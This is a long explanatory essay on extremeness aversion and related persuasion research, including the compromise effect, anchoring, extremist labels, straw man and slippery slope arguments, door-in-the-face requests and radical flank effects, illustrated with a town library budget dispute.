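Of the five explanations, this one makes people look least sensible. A phone that scores 60 on each of two features doesn't offer equal amounts of anything that matters, because whoever designed the scales decided what 60 meant. The effect requires ratings on the same scale, so it can't explain choices between cameras described by price and features. But if the treasurer's leaflet gave each budget scores out of ten for service and thrift, she could adjust the scales until the $2.0 million budget scored six on both.

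### Guessing a basketball score

People also avoid extremes when they estimate numbers. Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they have already considered, such as an opening offer in a negotiation. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons proposed that this happens partly because an estimate far from the first number feels extreme. They ran seven studies with 5,279 people in total.

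In one experiment, 1,165 people predicted the total points in professional basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. They could move away from the expert's number only up to a limit, which was six plus the last digit of their own phone number, so limits ranged from 6 to 15 points. People were less likely to move at least 6 points when that was the furthest they could go. Of those with a limit of 6, 44% moved that far, compared with 57% of those with a limit of 15.

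Fewer people moved by 6 points under the tight limit than under the loose one, even though the bonus gave those with the tight limit more reason to do so. Lewis and colleagues paid people for getting as close to the true total as their limit allowed. Suppose the expert predicts 200 and a participant expects 205. If her limit is 206, she should say 206, because that answer wins the bonus whenever the teams score 206 or more. If her limit is 215, she has no such reason to go above 205.

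The people with the higher limit may have moved further because they saw bigger numbers on their screens. To rule this out, Lewis and colleagues showed another 1,186 people the same row of numbers and changed only which ones they could click. With a limit of 5, 19% moved by 5 points, and with a limit of 14, 39% moved by at least 5. A study of baseball had no limit. People first said whether the number of hits would be within a certain distance of the expert's prediction, and their phone numbers again determined the distance. Those who had considered a distance of 1 then moved by 2.82 hits on average, and those who had considered 9 moved by 4.03.

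A phone number contains no information about basketball, and the participants had to pass a test of whether they understood where their limit came from. The information account therefore can't explain these results, at least if people reason about each case separately. Lewis and colleagues suggest that moderate values may seem safer, or that people expect unknown quantities to be moderate, an expectation they note is usually correct. People may have learned a good general rule and applied it where it had no basis.

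This gives the treasurer another way to influence residents. If she surveys them with a slider that stops at $2.5 million, a resident who wants $2.4 million has to push it almost to the end. With a slider that runs to $4 million, the same answer would presumably feel less extreme.

### How strong the effect is

Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016), in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*, combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. They called the effect robust, but its strength varied by up to three times the average, depending on the experiment's design.

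Whether researchers found the effect also depended on how they measured it. They use the change in the middle option's share of all choices, the change in its share relative to one rival, or the proportion of people who choose the middle of three options. These measures can give contradictory results. When Simonson and Tversky added the top Sony to the two cheaper cassette players, the mid-line Sony's share of all choices fell from 55% to 48%, which could be reported as a reversal of the effect. But its share relative to the Emerson rose from 55% to 84%, which could be reported as a very large effect. The 48% was also well above the third of choices it would get if people picked at random.

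The right measure for the treasurer depends on the voting rules. If the budget with the most votes wins, she needs $2.0 million to beat $2.4 million, so relative share is the right measure. If the winner needs more than half of all votes, a third budget could raise the relative share of her $2.0 million budget but still leave it short of a majority.

The table below lists conditions that make the effect weaker or stronger.

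| Condition | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People trade price against quality | Weaker | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| The product is something people use up | Weaker | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| Researchers compare a list of two with a list of three | Weaker | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| People know the product well | Weaker | Lang |
| People care more about price than quality | Weaker | Lang |
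| People may choose to buy nothing | Weaker | Lang |
| People pay real money | Weaker in two papers, no clear difference in a third | Lang |
| Options differ on more attributes | Stronger | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| Some attributes aren't numbers | Stronger | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| The added option is of high quality | Stronger | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
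| The product is practical rather than a treat | Stronger | *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* |
| The middle option also appears in the middle of the display | Stronger | Lang |

The result for non-numerical attributes is encouraging for applying this research outside the laboratory, whereas decoys seem to show the opposite result. Many of the experiments used students, so it also helps that Neumann and colleagues found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants in their 2011 analysis.

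That analysis found no sign that the effect depended on how far the end options were from the middle, though Lang cites an experiment in which the effect was stronger when the favoured option was closer to the centre of the range. So the treasurer probably gains little by proposing to close the library completely rather than for two days a week.

The library's budgets trade price against quality, and the treasurer is adding a low-quality option. Going by the table, both features suggest a small effect. But few residents know much about running a library, and none of them pays the bill at the moment of choosing, which both suggest a larger one.

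### When people have to pay

Most of the experiments asked people what they would buy rather than selling them anything. Lang went through 30 leading marketing journals and found 134 tests of the compromise effect. Only 17 had at least some participants pay for what they chose and take it home, and only two took place in a real shop, restaurant or similar setting. Participants could decline to buy anything in 22 of the 134 tests.

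Some tests with real payment found a compromise effect, so it doesn't occur only in questionnaires. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber also used real purchases, selling fast-food lunches to students, with mixed results. But the comparisons in the table suggest that the typical experiment overstates the effect. One likely reason is that undecided people take the middle option when they have to pick something, while in a shop they can leave without buying.

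Real money has the opposite effect on decoys. Lang cites a study in which the attraction effect was stronger when people paid. People may compare options more carefully when they are spending their own money, which would make it easier to notice that one option is plainly better than another.

### Longer lists and lists of gambles

Almost all of this research used two or three options. Sharif's *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 people, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from longer lists, in both real and hypothetical choices. A long list tends to have several options near each end, so none of them stands out. The effect was weaker for some long lists, depending on which options they included.

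A presenter who wants an option to look extreme should therefore keep the list short and put that option at the end, with no others close to it. If the treasurer listed nine budgets to seem thorough, including $2.3 million, $2.4 million and $2.5 million, Sunday opening would look less extreme because other options would be close to it.

Which choices are in the middle of a list can also mislead researchers who aren't trying to influence anyone. Economists often measure people's attitude to risk with a multiple price list, a column of choices between gambles in which one side gets steadily better. The row where someone switches sides indicates how much risk she will accept. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) gave such lists to 550 people and found that changing which choices were in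 the middle changed the estimates of people's attitudes to risk.

They then added a term to their model for people's reluctance to switch far from the middle row. This reluctance was large enough to matter economically, and once the model included it, the estimates no longer depended on the list. Someone who knows what the effect looks like can correct for it with data from more than one version of the list, but a resident with a single leaflet cannot.

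### Recent tests

The most public dispute about replication concerns decoys. Frederick, Lee and Baskin tried to repeat the five realistic studies of the attraction effect, two of them by Simonson and Tversky, and report in *The Limits of Attraction* that none of the results replicated. Lang recounts that defenders of the effect replied that some of the new experiments could not have produced it. A decoy works only if people can see that it is worse than the favoured option and are not put off altogether, as they might be by the mouldy apple that served as one of the decoys.

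Hasan and colleagues have since run a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's design before the researchers collect data. This makes it hard to leave a disappointing result unpublished. They found a robust attraction effect with apartments described in numbers or in graphs, though graphs weakened it. The effect was strongest when the decoy came first and the favoured option second. They did not test the compromise effect.

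Rosendo-Rios and Shukla set out to test for a compromise effect in subscription plans for ChatGPT. They asked about 300 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT had introduced new plans. One group could choose between a free plan with an older version of the AI and a $20 monthly subscription, and 66% chose the free plan. Another group was also offered a free plan that had the latest version but came with advertisements, and 70% chose it. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla concluded that they had found a compromise effect.

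The experiment can't support that conclusion. The first group couldn't choose the plan with advertisements, so nobody knows how popular it would have been without an extreme on each side. People may have liked it only because it offered the full product for free.

Their second experiment is even harder to explain by a preference for middle options. It added a $10 plan with the latest version and fewer advertisements, making four plans in all. The two middle plans together attracted about 41% of people, and the two at the ends about 45%. (The published shares add up to only 94.5%, so these are approximate.) Only 11% chose the $10 plan, the lowest share of the four, even though its price was in the middle. A proper test would offer some people only the free plan and the plan with advertisements, offer others the $20 subscription as well, and check whether adding the subscription made the plan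 with advertisements more popular relative to the free plan.

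## Describing an option, or the people who back it, as extreme

Suppose the council won't let the treasurer add a third budget to her leaflet. She can still call the $2.4 million budget radical, or write that library extremists want it. The list of budgets hasn't changed, so any effect on residents must come from the label, and explanations based on comparing the options can't account for it.

The philosopher Cassam (2021) observed that calling someone an extremist both describes and judges them, usually negatively. He asked whether the description has any definite content, which is a fair question because the word has no agreed threshold.

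### A golf club and its critics

In 2002, campaigners for women's equality objected to holding the Masters Tournament at Augusta National, a golf club that admitted only men. They wanted the club to admit women or the tournament to move. Badger recalls in *Tarring Opponents as Extremists Really Can Work* that many people came to identify the campaign with one feminist leader, Martha Burk, whose name often appeared in the press near words like "radical" and "dogmatic".

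Nelson, Gwiasda and Lyons (2011), in *Vilification and Values*, used this dispute to test whether such words reduce support for a cause. They gave 233 undergraduates an essay, supposedly from a blog, arguing that the PGA Tour should move the tournament if the club kept its rule. One group read that "people" and "citizens" were leading the proposal. A second group read that "feminists" were leading it. A third group read about "radical feminists", "militant feminists" and "extremists".

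The students then rated how much they supported admitting women and moving the tournament, and said whether they would vote to admit women if they were members. The group that read about radical feminists was less favourable on all three questions. Ohio State University's *Want To Defeat A Proposed Public Policy* (2011), a press release about the research, quotes Nelson as saying that these students were significantly less supportive than either of the other groups. It doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be small even if it was statistically significant.

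The groups also differed in more than the label. The extremist version of the essay described other positions that the campaigners supposedly held, such as getting rid of separate locker rooms and toilets for men and women. A student who disliked that idea had learned something about the campaigners, true or not, and might have worried about what they would ask for next. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of these positions, the researchers would have needed one group that read an essay with only the label and another that read an essay with only the positions.

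Badger's report partly answers this objection. Nelson and colleagues ran similar experiments with texts on the environment and immigration, and were surprised to find that even a bare label like "feminists" or "environmentalists" could sometimes turn some readers against a policy, perhaps because those readers already associated such groups with extremism. In other cases the label needed support from something like the locker rooms. The researchers didn't know when a label would be enough on its own.

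The essay was also odd in that it supported moving the tournament but called its own side extremists. In politics, the label usually comes from an opponent, and people can discount what an opponent says, as some do. Only some of the students were swayed by the labels, and Nelson told Badger that many people see such language as a red flag, because it looks like the last resort of someone with nothing better to say. The treasurer's leaflet may therefore have less effect than the essay did, at least on residents who know which budget she wants.

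### How a label can change what people value

Nelson and colleagues think the label works by changing which value people put first. The golf club dispute set equality between men and women against the freedom of private groups to make their own rules. Most people approve of both and have never had to rank them. When a dispute forces them to, they can judge each value by who supports it, so a value seems more important if they admire its supporters than if they dislike them.

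The word "extremist" suggests that a group wants to impose a good value excessively and without compromise. A presenter can use it to oppose a popular cause without opposing the value behind it. In Nelson's example, a snowmobile manufacturer wants access to national parks. It can't say that the environment doesn't matter, so it can instead claim that radical environmentalists care more about owls than about the local economy.

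To test this explanation, the researchers had 116 people read the blog entry and then rank four values by their importance to the dispute. The other two values were the prestige of the tournament and good service for club members.

| Value ranked first | Citizens backed the proposal | Extremists backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunities for men and women | 42% | 32% |
| Freedom of private groups | 41% | 52% |

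Almost everything that equality lost went to group freedom, since the remaining two values together got about 17% in one group and 16% in the other. This is the pattern the explanation predicts. But the 116 people were divided among three versions of the text. If the groups were about equal, each had 39 people, and the fall from 42% to 32% amounts to four of them. The standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. (The full rankings contain more information than these percentages, and a test on them might be more sensitive.)

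The order of events is also uncertain, because people who read about extremists may have turned against the proposal first and then ranked the values to match their opposition. So the drop in support is better established than the reason for it.

If Nelson and colleagues are right about the reason, the tactic has a cost beyond the single dispute. A resident who decides that free access to books matters less than low taxes, because extremists are keen on books, may carry that ranking into the next vote about schools or museums. Nelson considered this a problem for society, since people may come to care less about equality or the environment in general. (Radical supporters can also help a cause, by making its moderates look reasonable.)

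### The socialist label

Both main American parties use such labels. Live Science's *'Radical' Label Is Political Kryptonite* notes that Democrats called the conservative Tea Party movement "radical". Opponents of Barack Obama's health-care reform called him a socialist. After the 2020 election, the Democratic congresswoman Abigail Spanberger told her colleagues never to use the word "socialist" again, saying the party had lost good members of Congress because of it.

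Ozer et al. (2021), in *Viewed from Different Engels?*, tested whether the word "socialist" turns people against policies. They surveyed 800 Americans in summer 2019 and found that people understood the word quite differently. When asked to name socialist countries, people who disliked socialism tended to name places like Russia, Venezuela and North Korea. People with the most favourable view of socialism named 1.33 fewer such countries, on average, than people with the least favourable view.

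The respondents then rated their support for Social Security (the public pension system), welfare and free college on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers told half of them that these policies are popular in many socialist countries, and the other half that they are popular in many capitalist countries. Support was 0.03 points lower in the group told about socialist countries (standard error 0.09). This result fits well with no effect, but not with a drop of much more than 0.2 points.

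An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in two groups, so Ozer et al. checked whether the effect depended on people's view of socialism. They found no reliable evidence that it did. Among people who strongly disliked socialism, estimated support was even slightly higher when the researchers mentioned socialist countries.

Saying that a policy is popular in socialist countries is a mild attack. Ozer et al. tested a harsher one with a fake news article that criticised the American government's Covid-19 stimulus bill. Half of the 530 participants read a version that blamed the bill's failings on socialism, and the rest read the same article with "capitalism" instead.

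People's view of the article depended strongly on whether the word was "socialism" or "capitalism". Those who favoured socialism had an 18% chance of calling the criticism a fair portrayal of socialism, but an 82% chance of calling it a fair portrayal of capitalism. For those who disliked socialism, the chances were 50% for socialism and 33% for capitalism. The word had little effect on people's approval of the policy.

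That last result is weaker than it looks, because the approval questions didn't mention the bill. They covered approval of, and satisfaction with, the government's response to the coronavirus. In 2020, that was close to asking about Donald Trump. Republicans approved much more than Democrats did, and a single article about socialism was unlikely to change that.

Both experiments also compared one label with another instead of with no label. Ozer et al. chose this design because they expected "capitalist" to push people the opposite way and make any difference larger. This is reasonable for the question about pensions and college. But both versions of the article attacked the bill, and if both lowered support equally, the comparison would not detect the drop.

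### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation is that people had already made up their minds about Social Security, while few undergraduates can have had a firm view on where to hold a golf tournament. Americans have lived with Social Security since the 1930s, and most of them like it. Nelson said that labels work when people face competing values and are unsure of their priorities.

The words also differ in that hardly anyone is proud to be an extremist, while socialism has admirers. Fortune (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 66% of Democrats viewed socialism positively and 42% viewed capitalism positively. Pew Research Center's *About a third of US Democrats like political leaders who identify as democratic socialists* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 32% of Democrats and people who lean towards the party said they liked such leaders, 11% disliked them and 56%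 neither liked nor disliked them. Among the liberals in that group, 52% liked them and 4% disliked them.

An audience like that would make an attack less effective, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the label also failed among people who dislike socialism. They may have denied that the label fitted. Ozer et al. suggest that someone who hates socialism but likes her public pension will conclude that the pension isn't socialist.

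Another difference is that Nelson and colleagues labelled the people leading the campaign, while the pension question labelled countries where the policies are popular. A reader who learns that extremists are behind a proposal may wonder what they want, but Swedes who like their pensions aren't trying to change American policy. Only the golf essay also gave details about what the extremists wanted.

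We can't tell from these studies which difference mattered most. To test this directly, researchers could take one unfamiliar policy and one familiar one, and describe the supporters of each as "extremist", as "socialist" or without a label. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion for the treasurer is that the word "radical" is more likely to turn people against a new idea like Sunday opening than against the library itself.

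### Candidates who really are extreme

Labels may hurt people more than they hurt policies, but Ozer et al. left candidates to later research. When YouGov asked 1,100 American adults whether they would ever vote for a candidate who identified as a socialist, 27% said they would and 45% said they would not. *Californians inclined to favor candidates who are described as a progressive* (DiCamillo, 2026) found that voters in the state leaned towards candidates described as progressive and were divided over those described as Democratic Socialists, with large differences between generations. People in these polls were predicting their own behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how many votes the word "socialist" would lose a candidate in a real election.

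A label can lose a candidate votes by changing what people think he stands for. *How the Alt‐Right Label Informs Political Assessments* (2020) describes an experiment with an invented candidate who called himself "alt-right", "conservative" or neither. People thought the alt-right candidate held more right-wing positions than the unlabelled one and often, especially on race and gender, than the conservative one. They were probably right to infer this, since a candidate has little reason to give himself an unpopular label unless it fits, though an opponent has good reason to give him one even when it doesn't.

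If people come to see a candidate as extreme, that candidate can lose a lot of support. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* (2024) reports two conjoint experiments, in which people evaluate invented candidates whose features vary at random, so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. The participants were 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis. Some candidates proposed radical solutions to social problems, and some spoke in a rigid and dogmatic way. Being extreme lowered a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average. Extreme positions and an extreme style each reduced support, even for candidates from the participants' own party.

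But some voters prefer an extreme candidate. Hussein, Tormala and Wheeler, in *Why Do People Choose Extreme Candidates*, ran six studies with 3,136 people and found that this preference depended on whether people saw an issue as part of who they were. In one study, 399 Democrats read about Sam Becker, an invented candidate for Congress with either moderate or extreme views on climate change. The more central climate change was to participants' identity, the more they liked the extreme Becker and the less they liked the moderate one.

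The researchers also produced this preference on subjects that people had barely thought about. Dolan (2025), in *Linking personal identity to political issues predicts a preference for extreme candidates*, describes a study in which 752 people heard about a made-up ballot measure called Prop DW, but not what it would do. Those who heard that their party had taken a position on it felt that it mattered more to their identity, formed more extreme attitudes to it, and favoured candidates who took extreme positions on it. In other studies, Democrats became more favourable to radical changes in corn subsidies after reading that their party considered the subsidies a priority, as did people whom a chatbot had prompted to connect the subsidies to their core values.

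Some of these studies labelled the candidates "moderate" or "extreme", and Hussein told Dolan that the results held in those studies too, so the word itself can attract people. Columbia Business School, where Hussein teaches, explains that people want to make their views clear to others, and that supporting an extreme candidate does this better than supporting a moderate one.

This is compatible with an average penalty of 16 points. The average covers everyone, including the many people with no special attachment to a given issue, while Hussein and his co-authors compared people who cared about it to different degrees. They also asked only about candidates from a voter's own party. Calling an opposing candidate extreme could therefore turn undecided voters against him and please his base.

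Other research points to more cases where the label might backfire. Chang, Turan and Chow found that people preferred extreme candidates when they expected a close election, because such candidates set their party apart from the other one. The preference was stronger among people who identified strongly with their party. Meisels, Clinton and Huber (2024) showed 7,000 campaign donors descriptions of invented candidates, and the donors penalised more moderate candidates five times as heavily as more extreme ones. Research covered in Dolan's *Radical leaders inspire stronger devotion because they make followers feel significant* (2025) found that followers are also readier to campaign and make sacrifices for a leader they see as radical. Calling a candidate extreme may therefore bring him money and volunteers even if it loses him some votes.

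Germany's domestic intelligence service can officially classify a branch of a political party as "proven right-wing extremist". The Loop's *AfD and the politics of extremism classification in Germany* found that branches of the AfD, a right-wing populist party, were more likely to get this classification in states where the party was already strong. Someone comparing states could therefore mistake the party's existing support for an effect of the label. Heckhausen avoided this problem with an experiment on 605 Germans, some of whom read about the debate over measures against anti-democratic parties. Reading about it had no statistically significant effect on support for the AfD, although a sample of this size could miss a small one.

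The treasurer has to consider who will read her leaflet. The word "radical" may worry a resident who visits the library twice a year, but a keen supporter of the library may decide that the word describes her too.

### The straw man

A presenter who doubts that calling an option extreme will work can instead argue against a different option that really is extreme. The treasurer does this when she attacks opening the library day and night, although the proposal was only to open it on Sundays.

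In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński (2014) say that a speaker using a straw man misrepresents a position and then refutes the misrepresentation. The distortion usually makes the position more extreme, because an extreme position is easier to attack.

A speaker can also avoid naming the people he misrepresents. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) points to the phrase "some say", which hides who is supposed to hold the view and so protects the speaker from a charge of lying. If the treasurer said that the head librarian wanted to open all night, the librarian could deny it, but nobody in particular can object if the treasurer says that some people won't be happy until the library never closes. The treasurer may even be able to find one person who does want that.

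It is fair, however, to show that an opponent's argument leads further than he would like. Suppose the head librarian proposes opening on Sundays because a public library should be open whenever anyone wants to use it. The treasurer can reply that this would justify opening at four in the morning. She hasn't misrepresented him, because his principle does imply that. Her reply defeats his argument but not his proposal, which he will have to defend on better grounds, such as that Sunday is the only free day for many working people.

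In the first of three experiments in *What makes a straw man acceptable* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019), people accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted a speaker's argument than when it distorted his standpoint, the position he was arguing for. One possible reason is that people keep track of what someone wants better than why he wants it. If so, the treasurer would get away with exaggerating the librarian's reasons more easily than his opening hours.

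Someone can accept an attack on a policy and still support the policy. A resident, for example, might find the treasurer's speech reasonable but vote for Sundays anyway. To measure how much the speech reduces support for the $2.4 million budget, an experimenter would have to play the speech to some residents and not to others, then ask all of them how they would vote.

### The slippery slope

In a slippery slope argument, the treasurer admits that nobody has proposed all-night opening but says that opening on Sundays will lead to it. Someone who argues this way claims that we should refuse a harmless step A because it makes a bad outcome C more likely. This gets people to think about C while they vote on A, as a straw man does, but unlike a straw man it can be a good argument.

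Its strength depends on three quantities: how much more likely A makes C, how bad C would be, and how much good A would do by itself. Write *p*₁ for the probability of C if the town takes the step and *p*₀ for the probability if it doesn't. With *h* for the harm of C and *b* for the benefit of A, the argument succeeds only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h* > *b*.

Suppose Sunday opening is worth $100,000 a year more than it costs, and opening day and night would waste $3 million a year. The treasurer's argument then succeeds only if opening on Sundays raises the chance of opening day and night by more than 3.3 percentage points. She will probably talk at length about the $3 million without estimating that probability.

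A first step might make later ones more likely by changing what people count as normal. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) supported this idea with three experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. When the beginning and end of a slope were more similar, people were more likely to put them in the same category. If the town decides that normal opening hours include Sundays, Sunday evenings are close to the new boundary and may soon fall inside it, while four in the morning is still far outside it.

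The worse the treasurer makes the end of the slope sound, the less it resembles Sunday opening, and the less likely people are to think that one leads to the other. She can fill the gap with small steps, from Sundays to Sunday evenings to public holidays to midnight closing. Each may sound plausible, but if there are five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of reaching the end is only 33%.

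*Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) sets a stricter standard for a true slippery slope. The first step must commit people to the later steps or leave them no rational way to oppose those steps. Otherwise the speaker is only giving an ordinary warning about bad consequences. If the town opens on Sundays because people who work all week deserve access, it will struggle to refuse the same people an evening hour, but that reason doesn't commit it to opening at four in the morning.

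Philosophers once treated slippery slope arguments as fallacious. In *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, Corner and Hahn (2007) note that several have since taken a more favorable view, often citing historical cases of the gradual change that such arguments predict. Corner and Hahn also discuss an objection by Enoch, who used a slippery slope argument to argue against using such arguments at all.

People don't accept slippery slope arguments indiscriminately. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, summarise the earlier experiments as showing that people judge a slope by how probable its steps seem and how much its two ends have in common, which are both sensible things to consider. But who makes the argument can also affect how persuasive they find it. Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. PsyPost describes an analysis of more than 57,000 comments from political forums on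 Reddit, in which comments with slippery slope reasoning tended to get more upvotes. The researchers used ChatGPT to identify those comments. The upvotes don't show whether the predictions were any good.

### The false dilemma

The treasurer can also present a false dilemma by telling residents that they must either hold the budget at $2.0 million or pay for a library that never closes. The logic is valid, since rejecting one of only two options leaves the other, but the premise is false because it omits the $2.4 million option. A false dilemma replaces the real alternative with an exaggerated one, so residents compare the favoured option only with something absurd.

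Some dilemmas are genuine. If the law allows only two budgets on the ballot, or the library's roof will fall in unless the town repairs it, it is useful to say so. A resident can check whether a dilemma is genuine by trying to name a third option that the town could carry out, and here she can do so almost immediately.

Simonson and Tversky's experiment with cassette players shows how much leaving out an option can affect people's choices. Few students chose the cheap Emerson when all three players were on offer, but it competed well among students who could choose only between it and the top Sony. A shop could have sold more Emersons by hiding the mid-line Sony, even though that was the most popular of the three.

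Those students had no reason to think about a player that wasn't on the page, and nobody claimed that it didn't exist. The treasurer's residents, however, may already have heard about Sunday opening from the head librarian. The treasurer's dilemma fails as soon as someone mentions the $2.4 million budget, so it would work better in a leaflet than at a public meeting.

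## When an extreme alternative makes its neighbour look moderate

The treasurer takes a risk when she talks about a library that never closes. Residents may turn against the head librarian if they believe he wants one, but if they think somebody else does, his plan to open on Sundays may start to look sensible.

Suppose a few residents start a petition for a $2.8 million budget, which would pay for Sunday and late-evening opening. The treasurer reprints the petition in her leaflet to alarm people. That makes the $2.4 million budget for Sunday opening the middle of three options, as the head librarian's own list would.

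Whether this costs her the vote depends on two groups of people. Start with 100 residents who split evenly between the two original budgets. Let *s* be the number of Sunday supporters who switch to the petition's budget, and *m* the number who move from $2.0 million to $2.4 million because Sunday opening now looks moderate. Sunday opening gets 50 − *s* + *m* votes and the treasurer's budget gets 50 − *m*, so Sunday opening beats hers if

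*m* > *s* / 2.

If ten people switch to the petition, six converts are enough to beat the treasurer. In Simonson and Tversky's three-camera experiment, *s* was 21 and *m* was 28, assuming that everyone who chose the top camera would otherwise have chosen the middle one.

A popular petition could still help the treasurer by splitting her opponents' vote. An unpopular one is more dangerous to her, because it takes few votes from Sunday opening but still makes it look more moderate. If the petition's budget isn't on the ballot, it takes no votes (*s* is zero), and a single convert puts Sunday opening ahead. Simonson's experiment with unavailable batteries suggests there could be quite a few converts.

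All this assumes that residents compare the two proposals instead of lumping them together. Research on requests, negotiations and protest movements is relevant to when they make that comparison.

### A large request, then a smaller one

The head librarian could also create the contrast himself by asking the council for $2.8 million, accepting its refusal and then asking for $2.4 million. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. The name compares refusing the first request to slamming a door in someone's face.

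Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested whether people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. They first asked some of their 72 participants, students at Arizona State University, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. The students refused, as expected. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and they agreed much more often than students who had heard only the smaller request.

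Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similar rates of agreement. Their helpers put the same questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, Genschow's account for SPSP, a society of psychologists. Some people first heard another request about as small as the zoo trip. They agreed to the trip less often than those who had turned down the large request, so being asked twice can't explain the result.

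The usual effect is modest. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.14 across 89 comparisons of whether people said yes, and 0.08 across 53 comparisons of whether they then did what they had agreed to. If about half of people agree overall, a correlation of 0.14 means that roughly 57% say yes after refusing a large request and 43% say yes without one. The corresponding gap in what people actually do is about eight points. The technique worked better on students when the outcome was a spoken yes, so the zoo experiments may overstate its effect.

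There are two main explanations of why people may agree to a moderate request after refusing an extreme one. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrated them with a comic strip in which Blondie asks her husband Dagwood to let her keep a new hat, dress and shoes. He refuses, so she asks to keep only the hat, which is all she wanted, and he gives in. One explanation is contrast, meaning that the hat may seem cheap beside the whole outfit. The other, which Cialdini and colleagues favoured, is reciprocal concessions, meaning that Dagwood may feel he should give something up because Blondie has.

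The Cologne result fits both reciprocity and contrast, because after a small first request people have no concession to reciprocate and nothing large to compare the zoo trip with. Genschow reports that further analyses supported reciprocity, but a better test is to change who makes the second request. If contrast is enough, a large first request should make people more likely to agree to the smaller one even when a different person makes it, which should not happen if they are reciprocating a concession.

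*To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment of this kind. People who had heard a large first request later got a moderate one, to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. Only 22% agreed, compared with 33% of people who had heard no earlier request. Contrast predicts a rise. The experimenters had predicted a fall, on the theory that people who refuse one favour come to see themselves as the sort of person who refuses. (Unless each group had well over 100 people, a gap of 11 points could be chance, so the result is better evidence against a large contrast effect than for a real drop.)

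The librarian can therefore expect some benefit from coming down to $2.4 million himself. He can't get that benefit from the petitioners' extreme demand, because it isn't his to give up.

### First offers

Negotiators also open with extreme numbers, and the benefit there is much larger. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It expressed most differences in standard deviations, the typical spread between negotiators' results.

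| What they compared | Difference | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal, for those who made the first offer rather than the second | +0.42 | 80 |
| Value of the deal, after an ambitious first offer rather than a moderate one | +1.14 | 187 |
| Chance of reaching a deal, after an ambitious first offer | −0.42 | 13 |
| How the recipient felt about the negotiation, after an ambitious first offer | −0.40 | 41 |

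The average door-in-the-face effect on what people say they will do is a correlation of 0.14, or about 0.28 on the same scale. The gain from an ambitious offer is roughly four times as large.

But a seller earns nothing when a negotiation fails. In an invented example, a seller who opens moderately closes nine sales out of ten at a profit of $1,000 each, and one who opens ambitiously closes seven out of ten at $1,200. The ambitious seller makes $200 more per completed sale but averages $840 per negotiation, compared with $900 for the moderate seller. The real balance will vary. Petrowsky and colleagues note that earlier research often left out failed negotiations, which may have exaggerated the advantage of first offers.

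They also ran two experiments with 2,121 people to explain these effects of ambitious offers. Anger accounted for the failed deals and the bad feelings. The gains came mainly from anchoring, through a process called selective accessibility, in which a number brings to mind whatever would justify it. A buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 thinks of its oak floors and spacious backyard, and makes a higher counteroffer. Contrast is a different process, in which the first number makes the next one look small. Both can help the person who opened high, so a good result for that person doesn't show which one caused it.

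Negotiating over more issues, or more kinds of issues, reduced both the gains and the drawbacks. If the librarian and the council discuss staffing and opening hours as well as the budget, an outrageous first figure should matter less than if they discuss only the budget.

An outsider's demand carries less risk of this kind. If the petitioners ask for $2.8 million, the council has no reason to be angry with the librarian, unless it suspects he put them up to it.

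### Radical flanks in experiments

Political movements often have a radical flank, a group whose methods or aims are more extreme than those of the rest. This group may make the moderates look reasonable (a positive flank effect) or discredit them by association (a negative flank effect).

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with two experiments that separated a group's methods from its aims. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating and using animals. The group pursued its aim either by holding marches and teach-ins or by blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against the cruel treatment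 of farm animals.

In one experiment, support for a moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when another group used radical methods and 5.01 when that group used moderate ones. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both gains were statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the first experiment, support for the other group was almost a full point lower when it used radical methods, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

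The results fit a contrast effect. After reading about activists who threw stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees, people rated the second climate group's methods as less radical (14.9 out of 100 instead of 19.1) and identified with the group more. Simpson and colleagues measured these opinions but did not vary each one separately, so people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

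A radical *aim* did not clearly change support for the second group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the public trusts actions more than words, because a group can write its mission statement to suit its audience.

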